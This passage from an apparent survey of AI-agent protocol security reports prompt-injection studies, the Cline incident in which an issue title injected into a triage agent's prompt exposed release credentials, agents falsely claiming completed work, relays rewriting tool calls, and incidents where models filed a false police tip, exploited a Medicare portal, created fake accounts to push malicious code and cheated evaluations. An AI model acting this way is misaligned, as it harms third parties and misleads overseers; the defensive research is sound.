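| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Claude Sonnet 5, the public header mainly affected whether it sent a message at all. Sharing a record that really is public may be the right choice. But the header is only a line in the record, so anyone who can edit the record may be able to change what the agent sends out. The trials can't show whether the confidential header offered any protection, because the models shared so little from records without a header.

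In an earlier experiment, Mahapatra had a remote agent's message falsely report that someone had approved an action. Across 319 trials, including controls in which approval was still pending, no model asked to make a change. Mahapatra doesn't count this as resistance to the false message, since the task may have given the models too little reason to make changes. The message did affect Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped without acting in 95 percent of the control trials but only 25 percent of the false-message trials. In most of the remaining false-message trials, it ran a diagnostic that only read data.

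### Why the rates differ

The results vary partly because each study counts something different. Lupinacci and colleagues count the models that gave in, Paul and Nandy use the worst result among three models, and Han counts every run in which the model didn't refuse outright. In Han's runs with OpenClaw and the plain A2A note, models went along with the request 69 percent of the time, but the attacker obtained the protected file only 49 percent of the time. In many of the other runs, the host program blocked the attack after the model had accepted it.

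Attack success rates vary widely between models on the same test. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without added defenses, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5 percent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The high rates in the older studies are therefore weak evidence about current leading models.

A low attack success rate can reflect weak ability or frequent refusals rather than security. Only 2.1 percent of these attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but the model also completed only 28 percent of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it recognized that the test was about injections, and these refusals may also have blocked some attacks.

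None of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, but the researchers' 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate extends to 0.4 percent, or about four in every thousand similar attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also caution that attackers who adapt to a model may do better than a fixed set of attacks. Willison was similarly cautious about a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in Claude Code, and asked for more independent confirmation.

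*On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that recent models resist most attacks whose goal is unrelated to the user's task but fail considerably more often when the goal is close to it. The injected refund is close to the user's task because A's job already includes requesting a refund on order 81, so the attacker needs to change only the amount.

### The Cline release of February 2026

An incident at Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs, shows how an injection through an approved route can lead to credential theft. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), which includes excerpts from Cline's replies.

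In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent that sorted new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing a report, and the report's title went straight into the model's instructions. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and could run commands on its host machine. When Khan tested a copy of the project, the model followed a planted instruction in every attempt.

The maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, and the agent had no direct access to the release credentials. But its job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with the cached files to obtain the release credentials, which could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

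Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026, and received no substantive reply until publishing it on February 9. Cline removed the agent that day and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of software packages. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. It remained the current version for about eight hours.

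How the attacker got in is uncertain. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the saved files around the start of February and calls the sorting agent the most obvious route, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states more firmly that the attacker exploited the same flaw. Khan's more cautious wording fits the published evidence better.

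If the attack took the route Khan suspected, it began as misuse of valid permissions. GitHub delivered, unaltered, a real report from a real account, and the agent ran commands that its maintainers had allowed. The unauthorized release relied on stolen credentials, and Cline could have stopped it by revoking the right token. Preventing the first step required narrower permissions, and Khan recommended that an agent for sorting bug reports not be able to run arbitrary commands or edit files.

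## False statements sent over authentic channels

### Commands and testimony

Suppose B follows the narrow rule described above, under which A may request refunds within its grant and nothing else in A's messages counts as a request. An injected order in A's text then has no effect on B. But A can still falsely tell B that the tests passed or that a supervisor approved a payment. If B believes this, it may release broken software or pay the wrong customer while following its own instructions exactly. Defenses that separate instructions from data don't prevent this, because statements about what happened are data that B is supposed to use.

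Authentication doesn't help either, because it only proves that A sent the statement, and A may be lying. Ghosh points out that a lying agent can sign a false statement with its own key.

An attacker may have steered A, but agents also misreport their work without one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations whose outcomes a program had checked against the database. In 616 (about 6 percent), the agent announced a completed action, such as a refund, although the task had failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, its report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The researchers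 chose tasks that require laborious reading, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to subagents, the agents covered all the files more often. But 83 to 100 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

Some false statements are easy to prevent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tool had failed stated a value the tool never returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The agents reported the failure honestly when the tool's response marked it as one.

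B could also have another model read A's transcript and judge whether A finished the job. Advani tried this with five judge models and several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, because the judges treated confident wording as evidence of completed work. B therefore needs evidence other than A's own account.

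### How a Proof-Carrying Message works

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, attaches evidence to each claim. It depends on a signer, a service that holds the signing keys and keeps a log of what the agent does. The agent can't read the keys or write to the log.

1. A asks the signer for permission to call a tool. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
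2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. A can also run a tool itself and report the result. The signer records which of them made the report.
3. The signer adds every record to an append-only log and regularly signs a checkpoint, a short summary of the whole log so far.
4. A writes a message to B with its request and its claims, and attaches the log records that support each claim.
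5. The signer adds the time and a single-use number, then signs the message as coming from A. It refuses to sign in another agent's name, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true.
6. B checks the message against keys it already holds, without contacting A or the signer.

The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. The signed checkpoint contains this root. To prove that a record is in a log of n records, A sends B the record and at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, which B uses to recompute the root. For a log of a million records, that is at most twenty hashes. If A alters a record, the recomputed root won't match the one in the checkpoint.

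PCM has four types of claim: a test command passed, a named person approved a call, the agent reached a certain network host, or the agent wrote a file with certain contents. B gives each claim one of three results.

- Proven: the evidence is valid, and a record written by someone other than the agent establishes exactly what the claim states.
- Unproven: the evidence is missing, comes only from the agent, or shows less than the claim does, such as an attempt to connect instead of a connection.
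- Failed: the claim is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or the records don't support it.

B rejects the whole message if any claim fails its check. If no check fails but a claim is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat that claim as an unverified statement by A.

A claim that rests only on A's own report is never proven, even when the report is in the log. The log shows that A reported a pass, not that any tests ran. If such a report counted as proof, an agent under an attacker's control could skip the tests, report a pass and receive a signed record of the pass. The signer identifies who reported each result from the authenticated connection, so A can't label its own report as the executor's.

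Approvals need more care because agents choose the names of their own calls. A could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it and then cite the approval as if it covered a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the call, the request for approval and the person's answer. A can also claim that the approval covers its current request, in which case B checks that the approval matches the request.

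### Authority that starts with a named person

A claim describes the past, whereas a grant determines what A may ask for. No agent can create the first grant in a chain. A proposes the exact terms, including who may send which request, within what limits and until when. A named person must approve those terms, and self-approval doesn't count. The signer then issues the grant, which lasts at most 24 hours because PCM has no way to revoke it early.

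If the terms allow A to pass the grant on, attenuation applies to every further grant. B checks the whole chain itself, so it can catch some of the signer's mistakes. Ghosh tested this with 11 faulty but validly signed grants, and the receiving software rejected all of them.

In the refund example, Alice approved refunds of up to $200. A asks B for $120 and claims her approval. A attaches the signer's decision to consult a person, the request sent to Alice, and her answer. B confirms that the signature is valid and the message is new, then traces the grant to Alice and finds that the request is within her limits. The table shows how changes to this message affect B's verdict.

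| Change to the message | B's verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Accept |
| A also claims that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accept-unproven |
| A supports that claim with its own report | Accept-unproven |
| A supports it with the executor's record of a pass | Accept |
| One record's hash is wrong | Reject |
| A asks for $500 | Reject |

B reaches the same verdict on the $120 request when a planted instruction caused A to send it and the shop owes only $40. Alice did approve refunds up to $200, so the message contains no false claim for B to find. A might add that the shop owes $120, but PCM has no claim type for a debt, so the statement would still be A's unverified assertion.

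### A benchmark of 712 false messages

To test the protocol, Ghosh generated 926 messages from runs with real test suites, web requests, file writes and approvals, and labeled each one according to what had happened. The 712 false messages included invented events, failed tests reported as passes, edited records, replayed messages and widened grants. PCM rejected 626 of them, marked 76 accept-unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4 percent.

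For comparison, Ghosh checked the same messages under plain A2A and under models of six deployed protocols. These included the payment standards, signed agent cards, uAgents (a messaging system in which senders sign their messages), and SCITT (a standard for proving that a statement is in a log).

| What B uses | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | 712 |
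| uAgents | 702 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 |
| SCITT | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 | 504 |
| PCM | 10 |

Sender signatures caught little beyond replays. SCITT caught forged records but accepted genuine records cited for claims they didn't support. The payment standards caught most false approvals but none of the false statements about tests, hosts or files. Even a receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and signed web requests accepted 365 of the 712 false statements.

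Ghosh designed PCM, chose the kinds of lies and built the models of the other protocols, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently. Most of the other protocols were not designed to verify whether tests passed, and their scores mainly reflect that. Some of their rejections are also artifacts of the data. For example, Ghosh estimates that a faithful version of AP2 would have accepted about 553 false messages, not 504.

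Ghosh also used the benchmark to develop PCM. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including six that cited a person's approval of a smaller or different call. Ghosh fixed this and other faults, added messages to the benchmark and ran it again. The later result therefore doesn't show how PCM handles kinds of lies that its designer hasn't considered.

PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set beforehand. It accepted at least one lie, when the target was none, and it proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had independent evidence, when the target was at least 99 percent. The two claims it failed to prove concerned successful connections to a website that answered "not found", which the executor had recorded as errors. PCM met the other two targets. It left unproven all 72 claims that rested on an agent's own report, and two separately written verifiers agreed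 on all 926 messages.

The 10 accepted lies all relied on stale evidence. Five cited a passing test run from before a code change broke the tests, and five cited a file's contents from before the agent overwrote them. PCM accepted every message of this kind in the benchmark. An attacker who knew this would use stale evidence whenever it was available, so the 1.4 percent depends on the mix of lies and isn't an estimate of an attacker's chance of success.

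### What a proven claim leaves open

Proof that something happened doesn't show that it is still true. B can refuse old evidence, and if it has the file, it can compute the hash itself. Ghosh has also designed a fix for a later version. In each message, the signer would mark the latest record of A's session, and A would have to attach every record from the cited test up to that mark. B would then see a later failure in that session, but not changes made in other sessions. Each attached record would add about a kilobyte.

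PCM can't prove that something did *not* happen, because A chooses which records to attach. B can detect an omission only if B can determine which records should be there. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this principle to experiments on agents. In one trial, Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 runs in advance. When they withheld the final receipt for one run, the checker reported that coverage was inconclusive. A refund agent is harder to check this way, since nobody can list a day's customer emails in advance.

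Valid evidence can also be irrelevant. A proven test claim means that a certain command finished without an error, but the command may have tested very little, so B has to check the command against a list of test suites it considers adequate. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) similarly states that a valid receipt between companies authenticates what the receiver asserted but does not establish that the receiver carried out the task.

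### How a claim loses its unverified status

An "unproven" label protects B only while it stays attached to the claim, and agents often rewrite what they pass on. PCM claims concern the sender's own session, so B can't use A's evidence to prove the same claim to a third agent, C. B would more likely mention A's statement in ordinary prose, and C might take it as fact.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) measured this effect in eleven models. Acting as safety monitors, the models decided whether to approve 40 actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Each action would be legitimate with real authorization and risky without it. In one version, a note marked the authorization as a planning agent's unverified assertion, while in another it stated only that the action was authorized.

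| Monitor | Approval with the unverified label | Approval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | nearly 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that a label doesn't help a monitor that ignores it. Losing the label had a large effect on the other monitors, although the second note also left out who had made the assertion.

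Ordinary processing was enough to remove the label marking a claim as unverified. Summaries lost it in 10 to 13 percent of the outputs Hu checked, and models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36 to 90 percent. When Hu combined a summarizer, a memory and a monitor, approval of the risky actions rose from 0–5 percent to 57–81 percent across three monitors, without any attacker.

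A better summarizer kept wording about the status 98 percent of the time, but the two monitors tested with it still approved 43 to 48 percent of the risky actions. The summary often put the authorization first and the caveat last, where it was no longer clearly attached to it. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two Qwen models. The same instruction made a smaller Qwen model more sensitive to the missing label and caused Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

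Hu recommends that software carry a claim's status in a separate field tied to the claim, and that the monitor read that field directly. Hu didn't build such a system, but PCM's three results could fill the field. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the percentages may not hold for current leading models. The proposed fix doesn't depend on those percentages, because ordinary code can copy a field without rephrasing it.

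### Relays that can rewrite a model's response

False information can also enter between an agent and its own model. Many users connect their agents to a model provider through a relay service that forwards requests, often to lower costs or avoid regional restrictions. The agent has one encrypted link to the relay, and the relay has another to the provider. The relay has to decrypt each message to forward it, so it can alter a tool call in the model's response while both links work correctly. The agent then treats the altered call as the model's own.

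The user has authorized the relay only to read the traffic, but neither link can stop the relay from changing it. In May 2026, Luo, Zhang and colleagues studied the consequences in *Rewriting the Response Path*, using five models and their own relay. They used 60 test cases based on bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework. When the relay altered responses, 69.0 percent of the cases failed a hidden security check, compared with 10.5 percent when it did not. On smaller programming problems, 99.7 percent of the altered solutions that passed the public tests had the hidden flaw.

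The tests in those cases did pass, because they checked whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. An honest executor would have recorded the pass, and PCM would have marked the claim proven.

The effect extended beyond programming. On a general set of agent tasks, altered responses redirected the agent 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for direct prompt injection. Luo and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because only an injection has to persuade the model. The relay in these tests was deliberately hostile. As evidence that real relays misbehave, Luo and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 428 relays, in which nine injected code and 17 accessed credentials that the surveyors had planted.

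Signatures from the model provider would close this gap for tool calls. Luo and colleagues propose a scheme in which the provider signs the name and arguments of each call and the reason the model stopped, and ties the signature to the user's request. A small program beside the agent verifies the signature before the agent acts. The relay can still read the fields it needs for routing and make harmless formatting changes, but any change to a signed field invalidates the signature.

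The researchers' version rejected every altered response, accepted all 694 ordinary responses in one test and added about 3 milliseconds per call. Providers must take part, and the agent's side must obtain the provider's key by a route the relay doesn't control. The signature doesn't cover prose, so a relay could still change the explanation a user reads. It also proves only that the model produced the call, so the provider would still sign a call prompted by an injected instruction.

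### Whether signed evidence only moves the trust

PCM replaces trust in A with trust in the signer, so it is reasonable to ask what B has gained. Ghosh concedes that the protocol fails if the signer is compromised. Anyone with the signer's key can send messages as any of its agents, invent approvals and fabricate records. The current version uses one key for all three. Outside witnesses can help expose a falsified log, but they don't countersign messages or grants. B must also trust the executors, because an executor that records a web request under the name of a command-line tool could make a false claim about a test look proven.

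Trusting the signer instead of A helps because the signer is harder to mislead. It has a few fixed functions and doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a planted instruction can make A send false statements but can't make the signer record a test result that no executor reported. To forge that record, an attacker has to steal a key or compromise the signer or an executor. These are familiar security problems with known fixes. For example, B can stop accepting a leaked key, but no comparable step makes A immune to the next planted instruction.

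Some evidence suggests that independent checks also reduce false reports. In Advani's data, agents falsely announced success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks. The rate was 3 percent in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result. Telecom was the only setting with such a check, and Advani doesn't treat the lower rate as proof that the check caused it.

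Who runs the signer matters when A and B belong to different companies. If A's company runs it, B is protected against a misled agent but not against a dishonest company, which could fabricate the whole log. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls sign a receipt for the action. A thief who steals one service's key can forge only that service's receipts, and only until the service revokes the key. Unlike PCM, this requires every service involved to cooperate. But if A claims that a customer returned the goods, A's company would find it much harder to invent a receipt signed by the courier than an entry in its own log.

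## Misuse of valid permissions without an attacker

An agent can also cause harm when nobody has planted an instruction in what it reads or told it anything false. Misuse without an attacker is an action that nobody tricked the agent into and that passes every protocol and permission check, but that the agent's principals (the people or programs on whose authority it acts) would have refused if asked.

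### A goodwill refund

Suppose order 81 arrived late, and the shop's records show that it owes the customer $40. The customer hasn't written to complain. Agent A notices the late delivery while working through the records, decides that the customer deserves more, and asks B for $200. A truthfully describes the payment as a gesture of goodwill.

A sends the request over the protected channel with its own token. The request is within the approval for one refund of up to $200, so B pays it and the shop loses $160.

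This run contains no confused-deputy attack under the definition by Rajani and colleagues. Their first clause requires B's payment record to end up the same whatever an adversary supplies. The clause holds because no outsider's text reached A. Provenance tracking would also allow the payment, because every value came from the shop's records or from A. Signed evidence wouldn't help B either, since A's message is true.

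Whether this is misuse depends on what the shop wants. A manager who likes to be generous after a late delivery might approve of the payment, in which case it isn't misuse.

### Three explanations for the same request

A might have misread an instruction. If the shop told it to "make things right" after a late delivery, A could have taken that as permission to pay up to the limit.

Or A might have pursued an assigned goal too persistently. Suppose the shop told A to close every late-delivery case by evening, but the ledger was offline and A couldn't look up the debt. Instead of leaving the case open, A might request the maximum, which is sure to cover the debt. Anthropic calls this kind of behavior "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a model that "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

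A might also have a goal that nobody gave it, such as favoring customers over the shop. Anthropic calls it agentic misalignment when a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation.

B receives the same request in all three cases, so investigators can't use its records to tell the cases apart. They can learn more by running the case again with one detail changed. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation in a clear case.

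| Change | Misread instruction | Over-persistence | Goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that A may pay only what the ledger shows | A stops overpaying | A may still overpay | A may still overpay |
| Bring the ledger back online | A still overpays | A stops overpaying | A still overpays |

An agent with its own goal may also hide what it is doing, or pursue that goal when doing so doesn't help with its task.

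The agent's explanation of its behavior is weaker evidence. Anthropic learned this from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

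Anthropic studied these incidents with a method that also applies to misuse of valid permissions, although the incidents involved unauthorized access. Its researchers restarted a model partway through the recorded run, edited the evidence it saw and observed whether its actions changed.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which is consistent with it having misread its instructions.

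Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which fits over-persistence better than a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

The two explanations can overlap. When the researchers showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. The model's pursuit of its task may therefore have caused it to misread the evidence.

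Anthropic found no evidence that the models in these incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used purpose-built tests to look for such goals and found no confirmed sabotage, though models frequently refused tasks. That a model was pursuing its own goal is therefore the least supported explanation for the public cases, although an agent that hides its goal would also be harder to catch.

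### Web forms and a police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories. The table classifies them by whether correct software would have refused the action.

| What Claude did | Would correct software have refused? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Not if the form was open to anyone | Misuse of valid permissions |
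| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool | Yes, if the tool checked where the links led | Bug in an implementation |
| Reached data that required a token or a fee | Yes | Access past a restriction |
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Yes | Bug in an implementation |

The form submissions include a false tip to the Philadelphia police. During an automated test on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model submitted a message claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

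The model had permission to browse and act on web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The website accepted the false tip but marked it as spam, and police told Fortune that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic notified them.

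This is the clearest public example of misuse without an attacker. Incomplete instructions seem to explain the tip better than persistence, to which Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report. The model chose the task itself, and no restriction blocked it. Even with incomplete instructions, a careful person would probably have understood that a ban on destructive submissions covers invented evidence in a murder case.

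In a separate case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. If the requirement to stop was only in its instructions, and no software check enforced it, this was also misuse of valid permissions.

Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

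### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed a public website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching public healthcare costs and that anyone could request reports from the site without logging in. The model therefore had the same permission as any other visitor.

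The model went beyond that permission. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government the model had used the site's reporting page to send commands to the server, which carried them out. A correctly built server would have refused those commands, so the model used a software flaw rather than misusing valid permissions, and the server was what Hardy calls a confused deputy.

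In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI describes the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In September, investigators were still examining a claim by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that the model had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that it accessed personal records.

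The model obtained the health data it was looking for, which suggests over-persistence, but it might also have misunderstood which parts of the site were public. Rerunning the task with the limits stated plainly would help distinguish these explanations.

### Fake accounts in a cybersecurity test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. It had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to measure what the models could do.

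AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise across several models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

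In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Much of this attempt was misuse of valid permissions. AISI had intentionally given the agent an internet connection, and the hosting site let it open accounts and propose a change, as it does for ordinary users. The agent went beyond the exercise's intended scope, which the network did not enforce. If the maintainer had accepted the code, running it on other people's computers would have exceeded what they had allowed.

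AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had set up the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods, according to Cyber Daily. It also hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

But AISI also attributes the incident partly to the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports simulations that recreated the exercise. In them, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple misunderstanding would not explain these results, so over-persistence is more plausible. The researchers found similar behavior in models from other companies.

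Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

Incident reports don't show how common this behavior is. AISI has measured a related behavior, cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder, every advanced model it tested tried to cheat unprompted. A language model reviewed the record of each run, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed cases.

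AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. That definition would include an agent that broke through a technical barrier, which isn't misuse of valid permissions, but would leave out A's goodwill refund if the shop had no rule against such refunds. The tests therefore can't measure how often agents misuse their permissions in ordinary work.

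Models sometimes cheat even when they understand the rules. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

### Whether these are all specification errors

One could argue that every such case is a mistake by whoever wrote the permission. The shop should have approved $40, Anthropic should have banned form submissions, and AISI should have restricted its network. On this view, an agent that acts within its permissions has done only what its owners allowed, and calling this "misuse" shifts the blame to the model.

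The cases partly support this objection. Anthropic believes its four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the cases in its October report, according to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026).

But a permission only determines what an agent can do, and how often it does something harmful depends on the model. Let P be the set of actions a permission allows and G the set its principals would accept. If p(x) is the probability that the agent takes action x, and c(x) is the cost, the expected loss is

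L = Σ p(x) · c(x), summed over every x that is in P but not in G

Suppose, with invented figures, that model A requests the $200 maximum instead of $40 in one refund out of 100. The expected loss is $1.60 per refund. With the same permission, a model that does this once in 1,000 refunds has an expected loss of $0.16 per refund. Lowering the limit to $50 reduces model A's expected loss to $0.10 per refund, if it requests the new maximum just as often.

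Models can differ greatly in how likely they are to misuse valid permissions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was badly designed, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because changing the model made a large difference.

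The objection is more convincing as advice about what to fix first. A tighter permission works whether the model misreads instructions, persists too long or has a goal of its own, so the shop doesn't need to know the cause. AISI takes a similar view of its tests, which it says must prevent harm even if the models don't behave as expected.

To eliminate the loss, though, the shop would have to make P fit inside G, and G depends on facts that may not be known in advance. The shop can look up the right refund amount in its ledger, but an agent that fills in web forms has no comparable record of which submissions are acceptable. Banning all forms would have stopped the false police tip, but it would also stop the agent from booking an appointment or reporting a broken streetlight.

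## What formal analysis of agent protocols has shown

Narrower permissions reduce harm only if the protocols that carry them enforce the limits. Researchers have for years used mathematical methods to check whether ordinary internet protocols do this, but they started late on agent protocols. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, described formal verification of MCP as a largely open problem. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (February 2026) reported that research on MCP still lacked formal attacker models and analysis across protocols. Several groups have since begun formal analyses and have mostly found weaknesses.

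### How a protocol analysis works

A formal analysis needs a model of each party's steps, an attacker, a property to check and a search for violations. In Tamarin, the model consists of rules that take facts about the current state and produce new ones. A rule can use up a fact, such as an approval for a single refund, so that no later step can rely on it. A much simplified refund protocol needs only two rules.

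- Sending: if A shares a secret key with B and has a request m, A sends m with a code computed from m and the key. Tamarin records the event "A sent m".
- Accepting: if B receives a request with the correct code, Tamarin records the event "B accepted m from A".

The Dolev–Yao attacker sees everything A sends and controls everything B receives. The property being checked is authentication, meaning that B accepts only requests that A sent.

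Tamarin looks for a violation by assuming that one has occurred and working backward. Suppose B accepted a request that A never sent. Someone with the key must have computed the request's code. The attacker doesn't have the key, B only checks codes, and A computes them only for requests it sends. Every explanation leads to a contradiction, which proves that B accepts only requests A sent.

If B must also accept each request only once, the search finds the replay attack described earlier and lists its steps.

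The authentication proof also applies to the injected $120 request. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) models a similar protocol and lets the attacker choose every message that an honest party sends. Tamarin still proves that each message received came from one of the two parties, unless the attacker obtains their key.

### Unbounded proofs and bounded searches

The two rules put no limit on the number of requests or on how many conversations run at once. Tamarin and ProVerif can both prove properties for an unbounded number of sessions. This matters because some attacks combine messages from several sessions. ProVerif translates a protocol into if-then statements, such as "if an attacker knows this value, the attacker can learn that one." Tudorache and colleagues describe it as generally more automated than Tamarin but weaker at handling shared state that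 changes, such as a balance. Tamarin handles such state well, but its search may never finish.

TLA+ is a more general language for describing a system's possible states and steps. Its model checker, TLC, explores those states one by one, so the model has to be finite. An analyst might limit it to three sessions, three tools and eight messages. Any violation TLC finds within those limits would also exist in a model with higher limits, but TLC would miss a flaw that needs a fourth session to appear.

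### The proofs for TLS 1.3 and OAuth

In 2017, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used Tamarin to analyze a late draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that now protects A2A traffic (*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*). Their model covered every way of setting up a connection, any number of simultaneous connections, and an attacker who could steal several kinds of keys. They modeled six of the eight security properties that the draft was meant to provide and found that all six held, with a qualification about authentication. The project took about three months, and one of the generated proofs ran to almost a million lines.

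The qualification concerns a server that asks for a client's certificate, silently rejects it and continues the connection. The client can't tell whether the server considers it authenticated, so it may send confidential data that the server stores with data from unauthenticated clients. The TLS working group left this problem to applications.

The guarantees also depend on the endpoints. For example, a session key stays secret only if the attacker did not have the other party's signing key when the session began. Cremers and colleagues take this condition to mean that the other party is honest. The application data in their model is a random value, so the proof does not depend on what the data means.

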